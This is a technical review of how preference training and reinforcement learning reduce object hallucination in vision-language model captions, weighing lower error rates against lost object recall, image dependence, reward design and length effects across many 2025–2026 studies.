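The stopping share is the fraction of a model's improvement that early stopping can reproduce. RLAIF-V's share of 61 percent doesn't mean that early stopping caused 61 percent of its improvement, and Lee doesn't claim that it did. RLAIF-V doesn't stop early, and making it write longer recovers little of the lost recall.

The stopping share could also be high even if the trained model improved by following the image more closely. Such a model might no longer guess a fork beside every knife, which would lower its recall because some of those guesses were right. The base model would make fewer errors too if it stopped early enough to match that recall.

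The gain at equal recall isn't a pure measure of grounding either, because a trained model could beat the stopping curve without any improvement in vision. Stopping early removes only the end of a caption, while a trained model can leave out uncertain names anywhere in it. Lee tried a simple version of this selective omission by removing the names that the base model had written with the least confidence. This did worse than stopping early at the recall levels tested, so this rule can't explain the remaining gains, but a better estimate of certainty might.

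The base model may be able to do better than the stopping curve. When Lee asked it to describe the image "briefly", it wrote 74 words on average and had a recall of 79.0 on the first COCO set. Its CHAIRi was 11.5, against 13.2 for the stopping curve at the same recall. The interval for this 1.7-point difference is −0.6 to 3.5, so it could be due to chance. On AMBER, the brief prompt was better by 0.8 points, with an interval of 0.1 to 1.7, which excludes zero.

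The brief prompt still has higher recall than any of the four trained models, but combining it with an end-of-sequence bias would allow a direct comparison. If the prompt's 1.7-point advantage held at lower recall, RLAIF-V's stopping share would rise from 61 to 77 percent and CHAIR-DPO's from 77 to 93. These figures are only illustrative, since the advantage might well shrink as errors become rarer, but they show that a stronger baseline could leave much less to attribute to training. Yue and colleagues' results also suggest this, since training a model mainly on when to stop worked better than applying one length penalty to every caption.

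Lee's study covers one base model, one detailed-caption prompt and greedy decoding, and both COCO sets come from the same collection. The choice of base model could matter a great deal. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection* (2025) introduces GACD, a method that strengthens the influence of the image while the model writes. It also ends a response when that influence falls below a threshold. The researchers varied the threshold on five models:

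| Model | CHAIRi | Object recall | CHAIRi points removed per recall point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 11.5 → 10.2 | 79.7 → 70.8 | 0.15 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 8.5 → 7.5 | 68.5 → 53.0 | 0.06 |
| InstructBLIP | 15.0 → 11.7 | 75.1 → 68.8 | 0.52 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 13.7 → 11.0 | 77.7 → 73.5 | 0.64 |
| InternVL2 | 8.6 → 7.9 | 65.8 → 64.0 | 0.39 |

Stopping earlier removes many errors for the recall lost in mPLUG-Owl2, but few in LLaVA-1.6, which loses 15 points of recall for a one-point drop in CHAIRi. If LLaVA-1.6 without GACD behaved similarly, early stopping could reproduce only a little of a large reduction in its errors. But the stopping rule differs from Lee's, and GACD has already removed some errors, so the table can't be used to calculate stopping shares for these models. In Lee's experiment, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRi fell by about 0.5 points per point of recall lost, more than three times as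 much as in this table.

The same paper shows how easily a method can win a comparison that leaves out recall. Its supplement compares GACD with two rival methods whose CHAIRi scores for LLaVA-1.5, 6.9 and 6.7, were published without recall. With a stricter threshold, chosen to beat those scores, GACD reached 6.5, but its recall fell to 55.0, from 78.6 for the unmodified model. The supplement describes this recall as competitive but gives no recall figures for the rivals.

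Evidence from newer models is less direct. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) compares training methods on Qwen2.5-VL using a score that combines accuracy and informativeness. DPO raised this score in all three caption tests, while several methods based on GRPO lowered it. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares responses sampled for the same prompt. The paper attributes the lower scores to the model becoming more conservative overall. DPO's result is encouraging, but a combined score can't show how much of the gain the original Qwen2.5-VL could have achieved by ending its captions earlier.

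## Tests of whether the trained model uses the image better

At the same object recall, RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO make fewer errors than LLaVA-1.5-7B. They might follow the image more closely, or they might just be better at choosing which object names to leave out. Lee ran several further tests on the trained models, and only RLAIF-V showed clear signs of using the image better. It is also much more cautious than the base model.

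### Making the trained models write longer

If a model misses objects because it stops too soon, it should name more of them when it has to keep writing. Lee tested this with a negative end-of-sequence bias, which lowers the stop token's score and so delays the end of the caption. The strongest bias was −10, and the program cut off any caption that reached 512 tokens. The table gives the highest recall each model reached on COCO while fewer than 5 percent of its captions hit that limit:

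| Model | Recall points lost in training | Share of the loss recovered | Categories per caption | Added mentions that name a new category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 12.3 | 2% | 2.16 → 2.17 | 6 of 93 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 15.2 | 9% | 2.06 → 2.13 | 38 of 989 |
| CSR | 14.7 | 4% | 2.17 → 2.21 | 19 of 529 |
| HA-DPO | 4.5 | 58% | 2.83 → 3.04 | 101 of 1,224 |

CHAIR-DPO's captions grew from 78 to 117 words but mentioned almost nothing new. For the first three models, 94 to 96 percent of the added mentions repeat a category already in the caption. The scorer works by category, so a second bicycle would also count as a repeat. One RLAIF-V caption that already mentioned a cake, the people and a tie gained a closing sentence about a bride and groom enjoying their cake. On AMBER, the three models recovered somewhat more, 8 to 24 percent of the lost Cover.

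HA-DPO had lost little recall. It can match the base model's recall, but only with a bias so strong that 61 percent of its captions reach the length limit. At that setting, its CHAIRi is 1.7 points lower than the base model's, but its distinct-object rate is slightly higher. The apparent gain in CHAIRi comes from repetition, since 83 percent of its object mentions are repeats.

LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of the same COCO images include 47 or 48 percent of the real object categories that RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR miss. With the strongest bias, the trained models' captions include only 2, 13 and 2 percent of those categories, respectively.

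These results rule out early stopping as the main cause of the lost recall in those three models. Training instead changed which objects they name. That favours the cautious explanation, though not decisively, because a model that guesses less also loses some correct guesses. A different prompt might also recover more recall than a bias does, since HDPO's coverage rose when the instruction asked for 800 words.

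### Scoring the same caption with the right and the wrong image

A more direct test gives every model the same text. Lee took the base model's captions of 500 COCO images, which mention real objects 3,177 times and hallucinated ones 534 times, and fed them to each trained model. At the first token $t$ of each object word, Lee compared the trained model $\pi$ with the base model $\pi_0$:

$$
d = \log \pi(t \mid \text{image, earlier text}) - \log \pi_0(t \mid \text{image, earlier text})
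$$

Let $\bar d_{\text{real}}$ and $\bar d_{\text{hall}}$ be the averages of $d$ over real and hallucinated mentions. The separation is $\bar d_{\text{real}} - \bar d_{\text{hall}}$, which is positive if training made hallucinated objects less probable relative to real ones. Lee then repeated the scoring with the image swapped for another from the set. If the separation depends on what the image shows, it should shrink after the swap.

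Differences in log-probability are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A drop of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7, and a drop of 2.3 nats divides it by about ten.

| Model | Real objects | Hallucinated objects | Separation, right image | Separation, wrong image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | −2.70 | −6.92 | 4.21 | 0.85 | 3.36 [2.71, 3.98] |
| CHAIR-DPO | −0.03 | −0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.00 [−0.08, 0.07] |
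| CSR | 0.05 | −0.27 | 0.32 | 0.51 | −0.20 [−0.28, −0.12] |
| HA-DPO | −0.03 | −0.11 | 0.08 | 0.15 | −0.06 [−0.10, −0.03] |
| POVID | 0.12 | −0.30 | 0.42 | 1.04 | −0.62 [−1.13, −0.14] |

Training made RLAIF-V less likely to mention objects in general, and better at separating real objects from hallucinated ones. On average, it divided the probability of a hallucinated object by about 1,000 and that of a real one by about 15. If the base model gave both a 50 percent chance, the trained model would give the hallucinated object about 0.05 percent and the real one about 3 percent. About four fifths of this separation disappears when the model is given the wrong image, so most of it depends on the picture. The rest must come from the text, for example from learning which objects are often wrong in a given context.

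The fifteenfold drop for real objects probably exaggerates RLAIF-V's caution, because the captions use the base model's wording and RLAIF-V may mention the same object elsewhere or in a different sentence. In RLAIF-V's own captions, recall fell by only 12 points. Differences in wording should affect real and hallucinated objects more equally, so the separation between them is the more reliable number.

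CHAIR-DPO makes hallucinated objects slightly less probable, but it does so just as strongly when the model is given the wrong image. Training seems to have lowered the probability of certain object names without making the model use the image more. A difference of zero between the right and wrong images means that training didn't increase the model's use of the image on this test, not that the model ignores the image.

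The evidence for RLAIF-V is stronger than the evidence against the other models. Lee scored only the object word that follows "there is also a", and by that point the model already has to name something. Half a nat seems too small a change to explain CHAIR-DPO's large drop in CHAIRi. Much of its training probably affects earlier words, such as those that begin a new sentence about the background, and the image could matter more for those words.

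### Yes/no questions

RLAIF-V's advantage disappears on POPE, a set of direct yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image. RLAIF-V's accuracy is 3.4 to 5.6 points lower than the base model's, and the entire drop coincides with fewer "yes" answers.

Lee checked whether greater reluctance to say yes was enough to explain this. The log-odds of yes is the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no, and a model answers yes when it is above zero. Lee added the same constant to the base model's log-odds on every question. With a constant of −1.5, for example, a log-odds of 2 remains a yes, but a log-odds of 1 becomes a no. Lee chose the constant on half of the images so that the base model's yes ratio matched the trained model's, then compared the two models' accuracy on the other half. Adding a constant doesn't change the order of the questions from the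 most to the least probable yes, so the base model gets no better at telling present objects from absent ones.

| POPE questions | Yes ratio, base → RLAIF-V | Base accuracy | RLAIF-V accuracy | Base accuracy at RLAIF-V's yes ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.6 → 33.5 | 88.4 | 82.8 | 82.9 |
| Popular | 41.8 → 34.0 | 87.2 | 82.3 | 82.5 |
| Adversarial | 43.9 → 34.6 | 85.1 | 81.7 | 81.9 |

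The shifted base model has nearly the same accuracy as RLAIF-V and gives the same answer to about 97 percent of the questions. For all four models in the main comparison, the shifted base model's accuracy is within 0.8 points of the trained model's on every set of questions.

Half of POPE's correct answers are yes, so these figures also show which answers changed. RLAIF-V answers yes for 66 percent of the objects present, compared with 79 percent for the base model. This 13-point drop is close to its 12-point drop in caption recall. Its false yes answers on the adversarial questions also fall, from about 9 percent of absent objects to 3 percent. POPE's mislabelled yes questions may account for some of the lost accuracy, but the shifted base model is scored against the same labels, so they don't explain why the two models match.

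This result suggests that training only made the models more cautious, even with RLAIF-V. There was room for them to use the image better. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), researchers generated images in which a different object replaced the one the model was asked about. LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered yes 63 percent of the time, and Qwen3-VL-8B 34 percent.

The results of the caption test and POPE may be compatible. A direct question makes the base model consider one object, but in a long description, the earlier text can suggest objects that aren't in the picture. RLAIF-V may have learned to use in its descriptions the visual information that the base model already uses to answer questions about an object. That would be better grounding in captions without better recognition, but Lee's tests don't establish it.

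Yes ratios can also rise. POVID raised the base model's ratio by 3 to 4 points. Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* that ordinary DPO raised LLaVA-1.5's POPE accuracy from 84.9 to 87.6 while precision fell from 89.1 to 79.8. If the test had equal numbers of present and absent objects, the trained model would have had to say yes to practically every present object and about a quarter of the absent ones to get those scores. Recall that high is suspicious, and one of the figures may be wrong, but accuracy alone would not have shown the shift toward yes.

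### Adding the missing objects back

Since the base caption names about half of the objects that a trained model misses, the two captions can be combined. Lee did this with a method called base-guided object-category restoration:

1. Have both models describe the image.
2. List the object categories that only the base caption names.
3. Look up the probability that the base model gave to the first token of each object's first mention.
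4. For each object above a threshold, add "There is also a … in the image." to the trained model's caption.

Lee set each model's threshold on the first COCO set so that the combined captions reached the base model's recall. The threshold for RLAIF-V was a probability of about 28 percent. Lee then applied the same thresholds to the second set, on which the base model has a recall of 80.1 and a distinct-object hallucination rate of 26.9 percent:

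| Model | Object recall | Distinct-object rate | Added objects that are correct | Base model's rate when stopped at the same recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 66.4 → 79.2 | 8.4 → 21.6 | 45% | 24.8 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 64.6 → 79.5 | 7.6 → 25.0 | 41% | 25.2 |
| CSR | 64.7 → 79.7 | 12.2 → 25.8 | 45% | 25.5 |

All three models come within one point of the base model's recall with a lower hallucination rate, even though more than half of the added objects are wrong. The rate stays lower because the trained captions had so few errors before the objects were added. RLAIF-V's 500 captions name about 1,130 objects, and about 95 of them are wrong. Restoration adds 444 objects, 245 of them wrong, which brings the rate to 340 out of roughly 1,570, or 21.6 percent.

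That is still a bad trade for a reader who cares mainly about errors. The share of CHAIR-DPO's captions with at least one invented object rises from 15 to 52 percent, close to the base model's 55 percent. For one picture containing a truck, the base model had wrongly described a parking-lot scene. RLAIF-V's caption named no objects from COCO's 80 categories, and restoration added the truck but also a car and a fire hydrant that weren't in the picture.

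The objects that training removes from captions are little evidence of better vision, because cutting the base captions short removes a similar mix of real and hallucinated objects. Only 39 to 42 percent of the objects that appear in the base caption but not in the trained one are real, compared with 73 percent of all objects in the base captions. By Lee's figures, about 38 percent of the objects removed are real when the base captions are cut short until recall is about 70 percent.

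The base model could use the image to partly identify some of the objects that the trained models left out. Its probabilities separate the real candidates from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.69, which drops to between 0.52 and 0.54 when Lee swaps the image. Adding candidates at random, rather than by these probabilities, gives a distinct-object rate 1.6 to 3.8 points higher at nearly the same recall.

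The last column of the table gives a stricter comparison, which Lee added after seeing the main result. RLAIF-V's restored captions have a rate 3.1 points below that of the base model stopped at the same recall, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.2. CHAIR-DPO and CSR have no measurable advantage. When Lee restored only half of the lost recall, CHAIR-DPO and RLAIF-V both beat early stopping, by 4.4 and 5.4 points respectively. These results suggest that RLAIF-V's captions add something the base model lacks, but they don't isolate the effect of RLAIF-V's grounding, because combining two models' captions may itself help.

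### Other measures of image dependence

Other studies from 2026 mostly agree that ordinary DPO does little to make a model use the image more, although they test different models and tasks.

The simplest test compares the model's outputs with and without the image, both before and after training. In *Lightweight Adaptation of General-Purpose VLMs for Multispectral and SAR Image Understanding* (2026), two annotators judged descriptions of 30 satellite scenes without knowing whether the model had received the image. They rated 89.3 percent of the outputs physically plausible with images and 32.1 percent without, and both figures were the same before and after DPO. Training slightly improved the model's labels, so it can improve results without making the text depend more on the image. With 30 scenes, however, only a large change in dependence would be visible.

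Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, used a measure built much like Lee's. They gave Qwen2-VL-2B a helpful caption alongside the image and calculated how much the gap between the DPO scores of the chosen and rejected responses grew because of it:

$$
\text{CPG} = \bigl[s(y_w) - s(y_l)\bigr]_{\text{with caption}} - \bigl[s(y_w) - s(y_l)\bigr]_{\text{without caption}}
$$

After DPO and two of its variants, the values clustered near zero. A value of zero means that training didn't make the preference depend more on the caption. This is limited evidence about the model's use of the image, because the image was present in both cases and may have made the caption redundant. The result is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that DPO can work about as well on MMHal-Bench when the training pairs have no images.

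In *P²-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used questions about writing in photographs and divided the model's average attention inside the box around the answer by its average attention outside. Ordinary DPO raised this ratio in LLaVA-1.5-7B from 14.7 to 15.6, but on questions where the model's attention was already on the right area, accuracy fell from 66.3 to 65.7 percent. Their own method, which creates preference pairs by enhancing or degrading the image, raised the ratio to 18.7 and accuracy on those questions to 70.1 percent.

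Attention changed less than those ratios suggest. For the fourteenth layer alone, the appendix gives numbers almost identical to those ratios, but the average over all layers rose only from 5.54 to 5.64. The image's share of attention rose from 19.7 to 20.6 percent.

Attention is also an unreliable sign of grounding. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) reports that, in the layers where visual attention is strongest, models attend to the image about as much when naming hallucinated objects as when naming real ones. Zou and colleagues show a model misreading a bus number while attending to the correct digits. When they enlarged the areas the model was attending to, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions about text in images rose from 49.3 to 58.1 percent. The model had often found the right place without reading it correctly, so the accuracy gain in Zhang and colleagues' experiment is better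 evidence of grounding than the change in attention.

Preference training can also make a model rely less on the image. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B text and images that contradicted each other. When the image came first, the model favoured the text by 69 percentage points before preference training with DPO and by 88 after. When the text came first, it favoured the image by 68 points before and 66 after. The 1,834 training pairs were about conflicting evidence, so this doesn't show that training against hallucination has the same effect.

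Results from reinforcement learning are mixed. In *Thinking with Deltas* (2026), two reinforcement learning methods raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on visual reasoning tests from 43.0 to about 56 and 62. Replacing the images with blank ones lowered the trained models' averages by only 0.4 and 2.2 points, so most of the improvement didn't depend on seeing the picture. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) used questions that open models answer poorly without the image. Rewarding Qwen3.5-4B for grounded, correctly formatted answers raised its accuracy on all four versions of the test and on a separate set of questions, without changing the visual encoder. Learning the expected format may explain part of that gain, but the result suggests a model can learn to make better use of the visual information it already has.

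## Experiments that change the preference data or the reward

RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and the other released models differ in their training pairs, ranking rules and settings, so comparing them can't show which of these factors made the captions name fewer objects. Experiments that keep the base model the same and change only one of these factors give better evidence of the cause.

### Rewarding precision, or precision and recall

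Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, trained InstructBLIP to caption COCO images by reinforcement learning. They froze the model's own weights and trained only 20 vectors placed in front of the prompt. The program scored each finished caption with one of two rewards:

$$
r_{\text{CHAIR}} = 1-\text{CHAIR}_i = P, \qquad r_{F_1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}
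$$

$P$ is the caption's precision and $R$ its object recall. These are the results, with F1 calculated from the published precision and recall:

| Reward | Precision | Object recall | F1 | Captions with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 72.9 | 71.3 | 72.1 | 60.9% |
| CHAIR only | 93.7 | 20.6 | 33.8 | 14.4% |
| F1 | 93.2 | 70.2 | 80.1 | 17.8% |

The CHAIR reward gives slightly lower hallucination rates, but its recall is 20.6. COCO images contain only about three of the 80 categories on average, so a typical caption correctly names less than one object.

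The CHAIR reward has this effect because the expected precision of a caption is the average chance that its names are right. Adding a name less certain than that average lowers the reward, even if the name is very likely to be right. In the six-object example, a caption with only the safest name has an expected precision of 0.98. Adding the second name, which is right 95 percent of the time, lowers it to 0.965, and including all six lowers it to 0.79. Because the reward does not penalize omissions, the best strategy is to name only one obvious object. With F1 as the reward, the one-name caption scores 0.28 and the six-name caption scores 0.79.

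For every 100 objects in the images, the base model, InstructBLIP, names about 71 correctly and adds about 26 wrong ones. Training with the CHAIR reward removes 25 wrong names but also 51 correct ones. Training with the F1 reward works unusually well, removing about 21 wrong names and only one correct name, so leaving out real COCO objects can't explain the improvement. InstructBLIP's own weights never changed, so it probably already had much of the visual information it needed to avoid these errors.

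These results call for caution, because Nguyen and colleagues trained each model only once and the reward used the same kind of annotations as the test. The captions also shrank from 110 to 81 tokens. The researchers say the lost text was mostly redundant or invented, and cite the captions' similarity to COCO's reference captions. But those are only one sentence long, so the similarity is weak evidence about lost detail. In one example from the paper, the base model describes a skier passing orange flags, which the researchers don't mark as an error, and the trained model leaves the flags out. Flags are not a COCO category, so mentioning them doesn't raise either reward.

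The reward also depends on a correct list of objects. When the researchers replaced the annotations with the output of an object detector, the share of captions with an error rose from 17.8 to 22.3 percent. If the detector misses a small cup, a correct mention of the cup counts as an error, so training could discourage the model from naming small objects. CHAIR-DPO has the same weakness because it uses a detector to choose the preferred caption in each pair.

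Other groups have added rewards for coverage. Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Painting with Words*, split each response into small statements and have open vision-language models check them. They reward both the share of statements that are correct and the number of statements, to avoid favouring overly short responses. The balance between the two matters, because rewarding the number alone would encourage padding. *BalCapRL* (2026) combines a precision reward with one for covering the content of a reference caption. Its precision reward counts only correct claims about things a person could point to in the image, which discourages padding with comments on the mood.

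*SC-Captioner* (2025) trains a model to correct its own captions, with a bonus for correct changes and a penalty for mistakes. Removing the penalty lowered precision significantly, but keeping it may have slightly reduced recall.

### How a preference pair can teach omission

DPO has no explicit reward for precision or recall, but the rule for choosing the preferred caption can have the same effect. Suppose an image contains six objects. One caption names four of them with no errors, and another names five of them plus one object that is absent. The first caption wins if the rule picks the smaller share of wrong objects, as in CHAIR-DPO, but the second wins if the rule picks the higher F1 score (0.83 versus 0.80).

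This would happen often if the object names later in a model's captions were less reliable, as in the six-object example. A rule that counts only errors would then usually choose the shorter caption, even though the same model wrote both.

The way an editor fixes an error matters too. Let $A$ be the accurate opening of a description and $X$ a false final sentence. The editor can delete $X$ or replace it with a true sentence, $T$. The shared opening cancels out of the DPO comparison, which leaves these differences in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses:

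$$
\text{deletion:}\quad \log \pi(\text{stop}\mid A) - \log \pi(X,\text{stop}\mid A)
$$

$$
\text{replacement:}\quad \log \pi(T,\text{stop}\mid A) - \log \pi(X,\text{stop}\mid A)
$$

Training on preference pairs makes a false sentence less probable whether the chosen response deletes it or replaces it with a true one. Replacement also makes the true statement more probable, while deletion makes it more probable that the model stops after the preceding text or, if the false sentence is in the middle, skips to the next topic. Such skipping could produce captions like RLAIF-V's, which stay long but name fewer objects. To discourage omission directly, the training data would need pairs whose rejected response leaves out a real object that the chosen response names.

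Response length can also affect the loss regardless of content. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a paper on text-only models, explains that DPO encourages longer responses when the winners are systematically longer. By the same reasoning, it encourages shorter responses when the winners are systematically shorter. Suppose the winner has 100 tokens and the loser 120, and training lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.1. The winner's total falls by 10 and the loser's by 12, so the gap grows by 2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60, although the model has learned nothing about which response is accurate.

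SimPO, a variant of DPO, uses the average log-probability per token instead of the total. In this example, both averages fall by 0.1, so the gap between them doesn't change. But averaging doesn't add a penalty for omissions, and the model can still learn to stop after $A$.

### Corrected and corrupted responses

Amirloo and colleagues compared three preference datasets from 2023 and 2024. They trained LLaVA-1.6-7B with DPO on 5,000 random pairs from each to keep the amount of data equal. The MMHal-Bench scores here come from the judge that can see the image. LLaVA-Bench rates free-form answers for helpfulness, and MM-Vet tests knowledge and visual reasoning.

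| Training pairs | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.75 | 80.9 | 43.9 | 68.1 |
| RLHF-V | 3.35 | 72.1 | 39.7 | 64.7 |
| POVID | 2.93 | 81.9 | 43.4 | 71.8 |
| VLFeedback | 3.00 | 83.1 | 43.2 | 68.0 |

RLHF-V gives the largest improvement on the hallucination test and the worst results on everything else. POVID gives a smaller improvement on that test but raises recall.

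For RLHF-V, human annotators correct the errors in a model's response, and the corrected version becomes the preferred response. POVID instead corrupts a reference answer to create the rejected response. VLFeedback collects unedited responses from 12 models and uses GPT-4V to rank them.

Correcting an error often means deleting a claim, so RLHF-V's winners may say less than its losers. POVID's winners are complete reference answers and its losers are corrupted copies, so adding an error to a loser doesn't remove any detail from the winner. This would explain why recall moved in opposite directions. But the datasets also differ in their images, questions and writers. POVID's losers can be longer than its winners too, as in the boat example, so length alone probably isn't the explanation.

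Another of Amirloo and colleagues' experiments separates the responses from the images and questions. They kept each dataset's images and questions but replaced its fixed responses with fresh ones, which the model wrote during training and LLaVA-1.6-34B ranked. This experiment used the full datasets:

| Images and questions | Responses | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
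| RLHF-V | Fixed | 3.26 | 70.6 | 64.3 |
| RLHF-V | Fresh | 3.27 | 79.7 | 68.1 |
| POVID | Fixed | 3.07 | 78.6 | 73.5 |
| POVID | Fresh | 2.94 | 82.6 | 68.5 |

With fresh responses, recall returned almost exactly to the base model's 68.1 in both cases. The fixed responses therefore caused both RLHF-V's loss of recall and POVID's gain. The model trained on RLHF-V's images and questions also kept its whole improvement on MMHal-Bench, so the improvement didn't require naming fewer objects, though MMHal-Bench is a small test. These results don't show that fresh responses always protect recall. RLAIF-V also uses a larger model to rank the model's own responses, and its recall still fell. RLAIF-V scores responses by their false claims, while Amirloo and colleagues' judge compared whole responses, which suggests that the ranking rule matters too.

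Changing only the rejected responses can shift the balance between accuracy, detail and helpfulness. Replacing VLFeedback's rejected responses with corrupted copies of the preferred ones raised the MMHal-Bench score from 3.00 to 3.33 and recall from 68.0 to 68.7, but lowered the MM-Vet score from 43.2 to 38.0.

They also kept POVID's preferred responses but had LLaVA-1.6 write the rejected ones. The model repeatedly completed partial sentences from the preferred response with about 99 percent of the image vectors hidden, so it had to guess. Recall rose to 75.6, compared with 71.8 for GPT-4V's corrupted responses, but the MMHal-Bench score fell from 2.93 to 2.71, slightly below the base model's. These pairs made the model mention more objects without reducing hallucination.

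Tests of reward models trained on the same datasets suggest that the preference pairs contain cues unrelated to accuracy. A reward model based on LLaVA-1.5-7B and trained on POVID picked the preferred response in 99 percent of new POVID pairs, but in only 24 percent of RLHF-V pairs. One trained on RLHF-V scored 86 percent on its own dataset and 12 percent on POVID. Guessing would get 50 percent, so each model had learned something that often favors the wrong response on the other dataset.

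Amirloo and colleagues suspect that the reward models learned to recognize the unedited response, which is the preferred one in POVID and the rejected one in RLHF-V. When they ran reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on POVID, the responses of the model being trained collapsed. High accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore poor evidence that a reward model detects hallucination well.

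### Matching and controlling length

Sun and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward model raised LLaVA's score on LLaVA-Bench from 86.3 to 93.4 but left its MMHal-Bench score at 1.8. They attributed this to the model gaining reward by writing longer answers, which tend to contain more hallucinations. In their final method, LLaVA-RLHF, they subtracted a penalty based on the number of tokens, gave the reward model factual information about the image, and penalized wrong answers to questions with a known answer.

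With these changes, the MMHal-Bench score rose to 2.1 and the LLaVA-Bench score stayed high, at 94.1. Because several things changed at once, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the length penalty. Sun and colleagues also warn that short or evasive answers can score well on MMHal-Bench, which makes it a poor test of a penalty that favours short answers.

*Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) had to correct length in the other direction, because responses became shorter and often incomplete as the accuracy reward rose during reinforcement learning. It added a penalty for short responses that applies only when the answer is wrong, and this stabilized the length. The right length correction therefore depends on whether the other rewards make responses longer or shorter.

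Another approach is to remove the length difference from the training pairs. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) tests this on a text-only language model. The prompt asked for about 300 characters. The shorter response won in 68 percent of the pairs on which the judge's verdicts agreed, and after DPO on 240 pairs the median response was 75 characters long. Balancing length over the whole dataset didn't help. Using only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 30 characters helped somewhat, but responses still shrank to 170 characters. The paper attributes this to the judge's preference for a colloquial style, which tends to be brief, so the model could learn brevity through style.

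Balancing length also doesn't balance what the responses contain, as RLAIF-V's long captions with few objects show.

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) made pairs that are more closely matched in length and content. Many of the rejected captions differ from the chosen one by a single word, such as "two brown horses beside a blue fence" instead of "two brown horses beside a red fence". These two captions have the same length and name the same objects, so a model can't tell them apart by brevity or omission. The researchers used the pairs to train small scoring models on top of a frozen Qwen3-VL.

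Some of these scoring models still learned to use length. On one part of a reward benchmark, the 2B version's scores fell as responses got longer (correlation −0.57), while the 8B version's rose (+0.44). About a third of the pairs were not exactly matched in length, and the training also compared each chosen caption with rejected captions of other images, whose lengths varied. Exact matching might work better for DPO, which compares responses only within a pair.

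These scoring models also didn't reduce object hallucination when Li and colleagues used them to choose the best of 16 captions. This is unsurprising, because the single-word edits changed colours, numbers, sizes and positions instead of objects. A more direct experiment would train two copies of a vision-language model, each on a different set of pairs sampled from the same captions. In the first set, both responses in a pair would name the same number of real objects, while in the second that number could differ. If the first model kept its recall and made as few errors as the second, the omissions in ordinary pairs would be unnecessary for reducing errors. None of these studies ran that comparison.

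### Training on random pairs

Li and colleagues also tested whether the preference labels matter. They had Qwen3-VL-2B write several responses to each prompt and trained it with DPO on three sets of pairs. In the verified pairs, an automatic check determined which response was correct, using CHAIR for captions. The model-picked pairs consisted of the responses that one of the scoring models rated best and worst. The random pairs had a randomly chosen winner.

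| Training pairs | CHAIRi | Captions with an error | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 8.3% | 44.6% | 245 |
| Verified | 7.3% | 41.4% | 242 |
| Model-picked | 7.9% | 39.0% | 228 |
| Random | 8.2% | 41.2% | 245 |

The share of captions with an error fell about as much with random pairs as with verified ones. Random labels contain no information about accuracy, so this result doesn't show that verified labels help. However, verified pairs lowered CHAIRi by 1 point and random pairs by only 0.1. Li and colleagues conclude that the labels add little, which fits the first measure better than the second. They don't give uncertainty intervals for these caption scores, and with 500 captions, differences of a few points in the share with an error could be due to chance.

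Caption length explains little of the result for verified pairs, whose captions are only three words shorter, but it may explain part of the result for model-picked pairs, whose captions are 7 percent shorter. Lee's experiment with LLaVA-1.5 shows that ending captions earlier can lower CHAIRi considerably. Li and colleagues say that shorter captions don't lower CHAIRi by themselves, but this holds only if errors are spread evenly through the caption.

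The study doesn't report object recall, so we can't rule out that the verified model replaced some object names with other text of the same length. Its caption labels also came from CHAIR, which doesn't measure how many of an image's objects a caption mentions. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't show that the captions stayed informative.

This was also a weak test of DPO in general. The training loss fell only from 0.69 to between 0.64 and 0.68, and about 70 percent of the verified pairs were answers to questions rather than captions. Stronger training on more captions could show a larger difference between verified and random labels.

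Wang and colleagues ran a similar control on Bunny-3B and found that DPO can work about as well without the images. Their own method, mDPO, makes the training depend on the image, but the model still named fewer objects. Its coverage on AMBER was 67.4 percent, against 74.1 percent with ordinary DPO on the same pairs.

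## Effects on general multimodal benchmarks

Most preference data against hallucination concerns what is in a picture, but people also use these models to count, read signs and reason. General benchmarks test such abilities, and the answer format can affect a score as much as the subject does:

- **GQA** asks about objects, attributes and relations in photographs. The model writes its own answer, normally a word or short phrase, and standard scoring requires an exact match.
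- **SEED-Bench** has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions covering a wide range of visual skills. The model normally answers with the letter of an option.
- **MME** asks yes/no questions. Ten parts test perception, including colour, counting, landmarks and reading text, and four test cognition, including arithmetic and translation.
- **LLaVA-Bench** has 60 open questions about 24 images, and GPT-4 rates the free-form answers.
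- **MM-Vet** has 218 open questions that combine skills such as recognition, knowledge and maths. GPT-4 compares the answers with references.
- **MMStar**, which Fazli and colleagues used to test inference-time methods, is multiple-choice.

### Losses after ordinary DPO

Qiu and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with their own method, DA-DPO, mainly on a dataset called BPO. It has 180,000 pairs, whose rejected responses contain errors that a language model inserted or that a vision-language model made with a weakened image. They also used 10,000 pairs from each of two other datasets, VLFeedback and the human-annotated LLaVA-RLHF. Each cell gives the score before training, after DPO and after DA-DPO:

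| Base model | Pairs | GQA | SEED-Bench | MME perception | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
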